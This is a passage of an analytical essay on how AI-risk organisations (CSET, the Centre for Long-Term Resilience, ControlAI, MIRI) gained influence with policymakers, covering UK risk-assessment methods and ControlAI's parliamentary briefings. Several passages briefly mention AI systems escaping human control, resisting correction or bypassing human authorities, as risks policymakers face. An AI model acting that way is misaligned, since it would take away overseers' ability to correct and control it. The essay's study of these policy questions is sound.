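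Defenders have some good replies. Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had publicly named the first 15 fellows in its own programme and their hosts, including CSET. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such staff, and other programmes had long placed scientists and engineers in Congress. Blumenthal's licences would also have restricted AI companies, which counts against the idea that the fellows were there to protect them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that everyone who had completed Horizon's fellowship stayed in policy or public service. This suggests the training was useful, but it doesn't answer Stretton's objection.

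Reports like these damage CSET's credibility most on the subject its funder cares about. An official who learns that CSET's main donor fears advanced AI may expect CSET to warn about it whether or not the danger is real. This raises $b$ in the formula above, so the warning loses force. The same official has no reason to doubt a translated Chinese contract. CSET could therefore keep its reputation on semiconductors but find it harder to use that reputation when it talks about advanced AI.

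Toner told 80,000 Hours that CSET works hard to avoid pandering to its donors, and that some of them say this is why they support it. CSET's other funders give much less. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3 million in 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*), and another $275,000 in 2024.

### When CSET spoke about advanced AI

CSET used some of its standing to draw attention to AI safety, the subject that had motivated its funder. In 2021 it began a series of short papers on the main concepts of AI safety, which Toner co-wrote. Its testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee combined advice on staying competitive with a warning that using AI in critical systems without checking its reliability poses grave risks. Listeners interested only in China would therefore have heard about AI accidents too, as Open Philanthropy had hoped.

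Former staff probably had more influence than the publications. Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team, was the White House's special adviser on AI when President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Buchanan was already a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity when he joined, so he might well have reached the White House without CSET.

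Toner's standing in Washington also made it easier to oppose a powerful AI company, a benefit that the usual argument for credibility leaves out. She joined the board of OpenAI in 2021, and in November 2023 she and three other members voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors objected, and he was back within days. She told 80,000 Hours that she was the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. Because people in Washington knew and valued her work, people in Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation, and she thinks this contributed a lot to the board's ability to make the decision at all.

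In September 2024 she told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies were seriously trying to build AGI, and that many people inside them thought it could, at worst, lead to human extinction. This is the clearest example of a CSET researcher bringing the funder's original concern to Congress. But the senators had asked for AI insiders' views, so they probably invited her more for her time at OpenAI than for CSET's research. The Wire China has since called her a leading advocate for AI regulation. When the funder started CSET, it feared that such regulation would come too early.

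CSET made Toner its interim executive director in September 2025 and has since dropped "interim" from her title. According to CSET, she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, so senators were still consulting the organisation two and a half years after the reports about fellows. This also slightly eases Sempere's older worry that CSET's support for skilled immigration might make it look partisan.

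CSET has recently begun to focus more on advanced AI. In July 2025, shortly before Toner became director, it held a workshop on whether AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own development. That autumn, she was looking for a researcher to lead work on the most capable models. She told ChinaTalk that AGI had previously been too hypothetical for an organisation that works from evidence, but that researchers could now test current systems and extrapolate from them. Her explanation is reasonable, but it means CSET waited nearly seven years, while Congress was forming its first opinions about the technology.

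Her position is also milder than that of many people who fear AI. She doubts that governments can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. She would rather use the time before they spread to prepare defences, for example against engineered diseases. Officials may find this easier to accept than a demand to halt development. She concedes that this approach addresses people misusing AI but not AI escaping human control.

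Most of CSET's work remains mainstream. In September 2026 it was advertising for someone to lead its research on national security. The job listing, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, describes the work as studying how the American government, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively.

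## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and British risk planning

CSET won the attention of policymakers in Washington with research on chips, immigration and China. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a small think tank in London's government district, has worked on subjects closer to catastrophe. It advises on AI and biological dangers, but also on how the British government ranks severe risks of every kind and decides who should prepare for them. Its work on ranking and preparation is indirect, because humanity would survive nearly everything on the government's list. But officials use much the same procedures for an engineered pandemic as for a flood, so if those procedures handle rare events badly, they will also fail in the worst cases.

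### The proposals in *Future Proof*

The centre published its main programme, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), in June 2021, when Covid-19 had made ministers unusually willing to think about disasters. The report contains 19 recommendations on "extreme risks", a term that covers both global catastrophic and existential risks. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the centre, had both worked in government, Mercer in a minister's office and Dannreuther in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments. Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER wrote the report's sections on biosecurity and risk management.

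Some of the report's proposals were direct, such as keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons and making sure that companies screen all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. Others would improve how Britain handles any severe risk. The most ambitious was a chief risk officer, part of a scheme called "three lines of defence" that Ord and colleagues borrowed from industry. Units of two to six civil servants in the relevant departments would manage particular risks day to day. The chief risk officer would check their plans, and could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the whole arrangement.

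Ten of the recommendations came with estimated costs, which total about £53 million a year plus a one-off prize of £3 million. *Future Proof* put the cost of Covid-19 at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. In purely financial terms, the package would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another such disaster by about one in 5,600. That is a small reduction, but the report cannot show that the measures would achieve it.

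The UK government adopted parts of the scheme. Its Resilience Framework of December 2022 created a Head of Resilience, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the framework's promise of clear ownership for all risks, including catastrophic ones. But the Centre's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) shows that much was still missing two years after *Future Proof* came out.

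| Proposal in 2021 | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| A chief risk officer with power to hold ministers to account | A Head of Resilience who sets guidance and encourages good practice |
| An owner for each extreme risk | A promise in 2022; the centre was still asking for named owners in 2023 |
| Ratings of vulnerability as well as likelihood | A plan in 2023 to do this for slow-building risks only |
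| An independent institute to audit the plans | The centre was still asking in 2023 how the audits would work |

The Head of Resilience lacks the power that made the original proposal interesting. According to the House of Lords' *Are we ready?*, a parliamentary committee was still recommending in November 2026 a Chief Resilience Officer at the top rank of the civil service, under a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience.

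### How the national risk assessment works

The National Security Risk Assessment is a classified study of emergencies that could strike Britain, and the National Risk Register is its public version. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials produced the 2023 register. The department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of that risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. It estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period and scores the harm from 0 to 5 under seven headings, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Outside experts challenge the results, and officials plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

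Likelihood gets a score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means a chance above 25%, a 4 means roughly 5% to 25%, a 3 means 1% to 5%, a 2 means 0.2% to 1%, and a 1 means below 0.2%.

An existential catastrophe can easily vanish in this process. A department may throw it out as a highly unlikely variation. If it survives that step, the impact scale stops at 5, so the death of everyone in Britain scores no higher than a disaster that only just reaches the top band. A short assessment period then makes its probability look tiny. If a disaster has the same chance $p$ of happening each year, the chance that it happens within $T$ years is

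$$P_T = 1 - (1 - p)^T.$$

A disaster with a yearly chance of 0.3% has a 0.6% chance of happening over two years, which scores 2 for likelihood, and a 1.5% chance over five, which scores 3. But all steady risks grow in this way, so a longer period hardly changes their order. It also does little to raise the scores of the most extreme risks. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over a century. Spread evenly, that is 0.07% over two years and 0.17% over five, both of which score 1.

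The length of the period matters much more for a danger that is growing. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, while the chance of a natural disaster stays at 0.5% a year. Over two years the pandemic is less than a third as likely as the natural disaster (0.3% against 1.0%), but over five years it is more likely (3.1% against 2.5%).

When a House of Lords committee examined Britain's risk planning in 2020 and 2021, officials were assessing risks over the next two years. In the committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Roger Hargreaves, who ran the unit responsible for the assessment, said that a shorter period allowed a more nuanced account because the direction of a risk becomes less certain further ahead. But Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that with a two-year outlook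 "you get the wrong answer". In arguing for a ten-year period, Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* points out that hospitals and flood defences take years to plan and build.

A longer period would not have corrected the worst recent mistake, though. The 2017 register already looked five years ahead, and it rated the likelihood of new infectious diseases at 4 out of 5. The error was in its scenario, which assumed up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19. Officials had expected a severe pandemic but were sure it would be influenza, for which the same register assumed up to 750,000 deaths.

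### Who lengthened the horizon

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, recommends the centre partly for its policy record. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* says the centre contributed to the move from two years to five, a new exercise to identify long-term "chronic" risks, the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 biological security strategy. Founders Pledge also funds the centre, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, so it has some reason to judge the centre favourably.

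Government documents confirm the move to five years, but only for accidents and natural hazards. The Cabinet Office kept two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks. The change therefore left out attacks with engineered viruses, a danger that is among those the centre cares about most and is probably rising. Martin Rees told the House of Lords in January 2023 that two years was too short for this reason, citing engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

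The five-year timescale was not new, and the change partly restored an approach that officials had dropped. The 2017 register had also looked five years ahead. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, an earlier version of the security assessment had set priorities for the next five years and extended its analysis to 20.

Several others have a claim to the credit. In the January 2023 debate transcribed in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister attributed the changes to the committee's recommendations and to an outside review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* explains that the Cabinet Office itself commissioned that review. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) credits the Sheffield professor who led it. *Future Proof*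 came out before the Academy or the committee had finished, but it mentions that a review of the method was already under way.

The centre's influence may have reached the government through the committee. Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, who both worked on *Future Proof*, gave evidence to it, and Nelson sat on the centre's board. Rees and Des Browne, who were members of the committee, had ties to CSER and had endorsed the report. Toby Harris, who had also endorsed it, criticised the short horizon when he gave evidence. Founders Pledge seems right to say that the centre "contributed" to the change. But Vallance wanted the change too, and after the embarrassment of Covid-19 the government might well have made it without the centre.

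The UK Government reported in 2023 that it was working on how to define chronic risks. Officials had removed these risks from both the classified assessment and the public register before the replacement was ready. The 2023 register discussed AI mainly as a chronic risk. Its examples of harm were misinformation and, "if handled improperly", reduced economic competitiveness. In its AI strategy two years earlier, the government had promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) commended that passage in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, CSER's advice to the Cabinet Office.

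### Which changes could reduce existential risk

Of the four changes, the biological security strategy bears most directly on an existential risk. If it leads to reliable checks on DNA orders, for example, someone who wants to build a pathogen will find it harder to buy the DNA they need. Founders Pledge says the strategy includes recommendations from the centre but doesn't name them, so it is hard to judge how much the centre contributed.

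According to Founders Pledge, the defence strategy describes AI as a potential extreme risk and proposes safety measures. These measures could prevent an accident in which a military system starts or escalates a war, so they count as work on a risk factor. They would do little about a civilian company losing control of its own model.

The five-year horizon needs the most steps to reduce existential risk. A department has to give a danger a higher score because of it, write a better plan, get funding, and spend the money on something that would also work in a far worse disaster than the one in the scenario. This is most plausible for disease, because equipment that detects an unfamiliar natural virus would also detect one that escaped from a laboratory or that somebody released on purpose.

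Britain has often failed to act on its plans. Its 2018 biological security strategy had one page out of 48 on implementation, and a witness told the peers that officials had carried out very little of the strategy by the time Covid-19 appeared. In 2016 the government had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. A participant said that Brexit and other priorities left little will to act on the lessons.

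### What makes officials use research

The case for indirect work often assumes that an organisation has to be known and trusted before anyone will act on its findings. Two studies are relevant to this assumption, one about catastrophic risk and one about policymakers in general.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and campaign groups. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years and obstacles to dealing with them, then looked for patterns in the transcripts.

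Most interviewees thought governments were badly prepared and would change only after a disaster. They blamed rivalry between states, short-term incentives and lack of time. Yet they believed individuals could make a difference, especially before political positions harden. One described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member neither understood nor cared about the issue.

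Vocabulary also mattered to them. One thought that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would suit them better. Another hoped that within a few years they could mention existential risk to a general without being taken for "a doomsday prepper". This supports the centre's use of "resilience" and "extreme risks", which are terms a civil servant can put in a memo.

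The study offers less support for the idea of a chief risk officer. New institutions to protect the future did not come up naturally in the interviews, and one interviewee, speaking about bureaucratic politics, said that whatever "lovely system" you create, it doesn't work.

The interviews are at best suggestive evidence that relationships come first. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts, who introduced them to others, and people recruited this way probably value contacts more than most. The study did not measure whether research from a familiar organisation gets used more often. The congressional aide responded to an argument about catastrophic risk itself, so that story is not evidence that the interviewee first needed to work on another subject.

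*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies, mostly on health policy. The barriers reported most often were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. The aids reported most often were collaboration between researchers and policymakers, and better relationships and skills. So relationships matter, but counting how often studies mention a factor doesn't show how large its effect is, or whether the relationship came before the influence or grew out of it. Organisations can also improve access and timing without doing any indirect research. *Future Proof* did well on both, since it included costs and arrived while officials were reviewing their method and preparing a spending review.

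The centre's history also doesn't show whether officials first consulted it on floods or power cuts and only later on engineered viruses. It worked on AI, biology and general risk management from the start, and the changes that Founders Pledge lists all came within about two years. Mercer and Dannreuther also brought contacts from their earlier jobs, much as CSET's founders did.

### Feeling prepared

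General work on resilience could make the largest risks worse if it leads a government to believe it has dealt with them. In Britain, for example, the peer who opened the 2023 House of Lords debate recalled officials telling the committee that other governments regarded Britain's national risk assessment as a "gold standard". In 2019 an international index had ranked Britain second in the world for health security. The committee concluded that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could itself produce false confidence, particularly about which risks deserve priority.

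More plans have not solved this problem. *Are we ready?* counts dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected, and says that the government "appears complacent". The committee's own proposals also show that a general resilience agenda tends to produce sensible measures, hardly any of which would prevent human extinction. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists regional coordination centres, reserves of food and medicines, and duties on businesses to prepare.

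Defenders of general resilience reply that nobody can predict the next disaster, and that different disasters do similar damage. A solar storm and a cyberattack can both cut off electricity, so a hospital with generators is safer from either. The 2021 committee agreed, and wanted the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards preparing for disasters in general. Maas and colleagues also supported capabilities that work in many scenarios, but asked the government to name existential risks explicitly in its strategy.

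The reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. Broad preparedness is valuable against pandemics, including engineered ones, and it could help survivors of a nuclear war rebuild. Stores of food and medicine would probably achieve very little against an AI system that has escaped human control and is much more capable than its makers. Liu and colleagues conceded the same about hazards so large that vulnerability hardly matters. Preventing such a disaster requires somebody in government to be responsible for that particular danger. *Future Proof* partly anticipated the problem, since its proposed institute would have worked only on extreme risks and tested departments' plans against them. The government took up the general parts of the scheme more readily than the institute.

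### AI and biology since 2023

The centre has kept pressing for official documents to cover extreme risks. When the 2023 register came out, it welcomed the five-year period but objected that AI was missing from the list of acute risks, those that may need an emergency response. It thought the pandemic scenario was still too mild because the assumed death rate, 2.5% of people with symptoms, came from a 2011 influenza plan. The government's own modelling group had said in 2018 that a higher rate was possible. The centre also asked officials to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years.

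The centre's funding has since grown. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a grant of £4 million over three years and an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. The foundation made the grant under its programmes on advanced AI and biosecurity, but the centre may spend it on any of its work. The centre had nine staff when Founders Pledge evaluated it in 2023, and planned to have fifteen by 2025.

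By November 2026, AI dominated the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's public description of itself. Its examples of extreme risks are natural or AI-engineered pandemics, the handover of important decisions to AI, AI-driven threats to democracy, and accidents with AI in critical infrastructure. The centre says nuclear weapons and extreme climate change are outside its current focus. *Future Proof* had also left both out, on the grounds that policymakers already paid them more attention.

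In 2021 *Future Proof* cited experts who saw a significant chance of human-level AI "in the coming decades", far beyond any period the Cabinet Office was considering. AI has since advanced so quickly that even a two-year assessment ought to include the loss of control over an AI system. Its inclusion now depends less on how far ahead the assessment looks than on whether a department is willing to write the scenario.

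## ControlAI and MIRI, which put extinction risk first

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience writes to officials about "extreme risks". ControlAI, another group that lobbies British politicians, asks them to sign a statement with the word "extinction" in its first sentence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is blunter and says that superintelligence will kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Neither ControlAI nor MIRI does side work on biodiversity, insurance or chip exports, so they are a useful comparison for the groups described so far. Several of those groups hoped that work on safer subjects would get people to listen to them about the most dangerous ones.

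### Why credit might have to come first

The psychologist Edwin Hollander supplied the theory behind this hope. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) tried to explain why leaders seem to uphold their group's norms but also have more freedom than anyone else to change them. He argued that a member first builds up goodwill, which he called idiosyncrasy credit, by being useful and following the rules, and can later use it to break them.

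Hollander tested the idea in 1960 with twelve groups of four engineering students, each joined by a confederate who was secretly working for him. In each of fifteen trials, the group chose a row from a table of gains and losses. The confederate recommended the right row in eleven of the trials. The members had agreed beforehand on rules, such as the order in which they would speak. In some groups the confederate broke these rules in the early trials, for example by speaking out of turn. In others he broke them later, throughout or not at all.

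Hollander measured how often each group adopted the confederate's recommendation. The confederate's influence grew as the students saw that he was usually right, but it grew less if he had broken the rules early. A confederate who followed the rules at first could break them later and stay influential.

The result supports conforming first, though each comparison depends on only a few groups. It applies only loosely to existential-risk organisations, because the confederate gained influence by being right about the problem the group was trying to solve. Hollander's experiment can't show whether officials who have seen a centre do good work on biodiversity will then trust it about AI.

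Peter Wildeford made a similar argument to effective altruists in 2014, in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. He argued that someone who urges friends to give away half their income, stop eating meat and have their bodies frozen after death will probably persuade them of nothing. He advised choosing the most important of these ideas and being conventional about everything else, including clothes. He said he did not think his evidence was "all that strong".

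The advice about weirdness points could equally support ControlAI's openness about extinction, although people often cite it as a reason to keep quiet. If an audience will accept only one strange claim from an organisation, the organisation should presumably choose the one that matters most. ControlAI also follows the advice to dress conventionally. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, tells other campaigners to wear a suit.

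Two replies to the idea complicate it further. *Can you gain weirdness points* points out that idiosyncrasy credit depends on the expectations of a particular group, so credit earned with conservation scientists may not count with a defence minister. *The economy of weirdness* considers views that divide people. Someone who calls for abolishing the minimum wage gains some devoted friends and some enemies, and making another free-market proposal then changes little, because the same people will like or dislike it. Divisive views can therefore help a campaign that needs a few committed allies, but they help less in passing a law, which needs a majority.

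In 2021 the reviewer who criticised near-term AI work gave a different reason for not lobbying governments yet. The reviewer thought that governments make technical policy largely on expert advice, so no useful law on AI would pass until leading AI researchers agreed about the danger. The reviewer expected earlier lobbying to make agreement less likely, because researchers would see it as an ignorant attack, like some opposition to genetically modified crops, and would come to see safety as imposed by outsiders. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also thought in 2019 that it was too early to press governments on AI, but the reviewer's argument has the advantage of including a condition that one can check.

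### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI has tried several ways of getting its message across. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded its predecessor, the Singularity Institute, in 2000. In 2013 the organisation took its present name, stopped running public conferences and concentrated on mathematics. It invited mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops, published a technical agenda and wrote papers for academic venues. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute co-wrote one of these papers, on AI systems that don't resist correction. MIRI wanted to turn a vague worry into definite problems that outside researchers could work on.

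This was an attempt to earn academic credibility through research on the main danger. MIRI never tried to earn it through indirect research, as the Cambridge and Oxford centres did, partly because it had no university to satisfy.

In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced that the institute would keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. He feared that some results might help companies build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted his researchers to think without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to share. Under the policy, MIRI gave up much of the standing that published work brings. At the end of 2020 it reported that the research had fallen well short of its hopes.

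MIRI turned to public advocacy in 2023. That March, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the training of the most advanced AI everywhere, and people laughed when a reporter quoted the article at a White House briefing. In December Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, took part in a Senate forum on the worst dangers of AI. In early 2024 Bourgon explained that MIRI had changed strategy because its leaders had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to development. They also thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the public and policymakers much more willing to listen.

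Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the goals its makers intend, and call for a treaty to stop anyone from building one.

MIRI's history counts against a strict reading of Hollander. After publishing little of its main research for five years, it should have had hardly any credit left, yet it reached the Senate and the bestseller lists. But its history also counts against the idea that candour is enough, because Yudkowsky had been warning about extinction for well over a decade before 2023 and few officials noticed. The comparison is rough, since MIRI made little effort to reach officials in those years. MIRI's own explanation is that the audience had changed.

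### The case for candour

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, argued angrily for speaking plainly in their October 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop the race to build AGI but publicly supported much milder measures. Their main example was voluntary policies under which AI companies promise to add safeguards or pause when their models reach certain levels of danger. They thought supporters of these policies were misleading the public to look reasonable.

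They also described a practical problem. If most people who want to stop the race ask for something milder, the few who say what they think look like extremists, and nobody can tell how many people agree with them. Their evidence came from public statements and private conversations. It can show that some people were holding back, but not how politicians would have reacted if those people had spoken openly.

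Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025) that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. An adviser who mentions extinction apologetically invites them to dismiss it as foolish, while one who calmly presents it as a serious problem is more likely to get a serious answer. Soares added that people can now raise the risk without sounding like cranks, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said similar things.

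Soares relied on his own experience, including meetings with officials that went better than cautious colleagues had expected. He also pointed to endorsements of his book from people who had worked in national security. These show that he has supporters with that background, but not how common they are, because people who dislike a book seldom endorse it. Soares also could not have made his second argument in 2014, when Wildeford gave his advice.

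### How ControlAI briefs politicians

ControlAI has tested these ideas on a much larger scale. Its head, Andrea Miotti, used to work at Conjecture. The organisation had earlier campaigned against deepfakes, a safer subject, but says it had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing politicians about superintelligence.

García Martínez describes ControlAI's method in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI writes to politicians of every party and asks for a meeting. Usually two of its staff attend, explain the danger and ask the politician to support a public statement. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she held over 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with politicians themselves and 14 with their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish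 legislatures 22%.

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

When García Martínez first showed this to several MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and over 100 politicians had signed by February 2026. This is the best evidence in the debate that insiders can be too cautious about language. The interviewee who told Nathan and Hyams that "tail end risk mitigation" would suit senior leaders better may have made the same mistake.

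Some of García Martínez's advice would suit any lobbyist. She urges campaigners to admit what they don't know and to accept the coffee an MP offers, because people help those they have got to know. After one politician interrupted her to ask what they could do about superintelligence, she began suggesting a next step early in each meeting. She also learned a good deal by answering unexpected objections. Direct work can therefore also teach the skill in dealing with institutions that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to gain from indirect work.

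ControlAI is blunter about the danger than about the remedy, and it introduces its demands gradually. Its statement asks for regulation rather than a ban, and García Martínez says her team began to argue for prohibition as politicians came to understand the subject. ControlAI also describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, a kind of problem politicians already know. Leahy and Alfour might not object, since ControlAI doesn't hide its aim.

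### What the numbers show

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, including 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. The count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an essay by lgonza and a co-author that compares the campaign with eight others. Both belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped found, a conflict of interest they declare. They conclude that ControlAI recruited supporters about as fast as any campaign they studied, with only about three staff working on Parliament. The annual rates below are calculated from their totals.

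| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 politicians | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a law on climate and nature | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI's rate drops to about 70 a year counting only Westminster and to about 35 counting only MPs, well below the People's Pledge. The 16 months also start in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Still, the other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Climate change was a familiar subject by 2005, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and polls showing that 61% of the public wanted a referendum.

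According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, which may partly explain the high rate. The meetings also can't account for all the signatures. If about 150 of the 160 or so meetings by May were first briefings, they would have produced at most 73 signatures, and the other 50 or so would have come from politicians who signed without a briefing or before it began.

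García Martínez explains that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and growth was then steady until the campaign had 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the message spread by itself. ControlAI calls this building common knowledge, which means that people believe something and know that others believe it too.

Suppose 60 politicians are privately worried about AI, but 50 of them will say so only after ten colleagues have. If nobody speaks, each may assume that the others aren't worried. Once a campaign finds the ten who will speak first, the other 50 can follow quickly. This is valuable, because 60 public supporters can accomplish more than 60 silent ones. But the campaign has not changed anybody's mind about the danger, since the politicians had formed their opinions earlier, for some other reason.

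### Whether candour did it

By 2024 there were many other reasons. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was so short that people who disagreed about the remedy could all sign it. It largely met the condition that the 2021 reviewer had set for lobbying, though it did not show that all experts agreed.

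ControlAI's own statement opens by citing this one, so the organisation relied on the credit of people who had spent decades becoming authorities on AI. In that sense, its approach is consistent with Hollander's theory. The experts also resemble his confederate, because politicians wanted to know about AI and these people had been right about how to build it. But hardly any of their credit came from indirect research at existential-risk organisations. Hinton, for example, is known for his work on neural networks, and would have the same reputation if no such organisation had existed.

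Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was well known among AI researchers for ordinary technical work, including a test that companies used for years to compare their language models. That probably helped him get the signatures, which makes his case harder to reconcile with the view that conventional work is a distraction. The work was in his own field and closely related to the danger, much like the AI papers that the Future of Humanity Institute wrote to satisfy sceptical practitioners.

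Britain had also hosted the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies that build the most powerful models. lgonza rates the novelty of ControlAI's issue "very high", which is fair for extinction risk. The policy request was less novel because it asked the governing party to keep its manifesto promise, which Labour MPs could support at little risk.

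García Martínez herself credits two outside changes. Deepfakes became a political problem that MPs could not ignore, and AI improved so visibly that the subject felt immediate. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). He was answering Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who later led a push through ControlAI to have AI formally recognised as a security threat (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

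The quieter organisations' contribution is harder to judge. They had been active in the House of Lords for years, through Martin Rees and the all-party group that CSER's researchers mentored. Some peers already knew the subject. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) includes a speech by a peer who asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in Britain. The peer had first spoken about the danger in the House while in their twenties. If the organisations' earlier work had an influence, politicians who had dealt with CSER or the all-party group might have signed sooner than others, but nobody has published such a comparison.

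Canada offers a partial test of whether a campaign needs think tanks to prepare politicians first, since British think tanks had done little to prepare Canada's. lgonza reports that a single ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists Bourgon and Tegmark among the witnesses at the series of parliamentary hearings that followed. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes a statement that goes further than the British one by asking Canada to negotiate an international prohibition. So a campaign can win lawmakers' attention without years of local groundwork by think tanks. But Hinton and Bengio both live in Canada and are famous there, which must have made the first meetings easier to get.

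These cases don't distinguish the effect of candour from that of timing, because ControlAI has only ever used the word "extinction" with politicians who had seen ChatGPT. A 50% signing rate after briefings on extinction in 2026 would mean candour helped if only 30% of politicians would have signed after a milder briefing, and hurt if 70% would have. ControlAI writes to enough people to test this by sending politicians either a candid or a milder first email, chosen at random, and comparing how many accept a meeting and what they do afterwards.

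Even without it, the record is enough to reject the claim that an organisation must first work on safer subjects to get a hearing about extinction. That may have been true in 2014, but by 2025 it was false in Britain for a group with no contacts and about three people working on Parliament. CSET's experience in Washington is compatible with this, because CSET started in 2019 and got its early access mostly through its staff.

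### Signatures and laws

ControlAI has had much less success with governments. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. The campaign was also far from a majority, with about 47 of 650 MPs.

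On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in Britain. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill would cover systems that could damage national security by displacing or bypassing the human authorities in charge. It would restrict the steps that lead to such systems, punish offenders with fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill.

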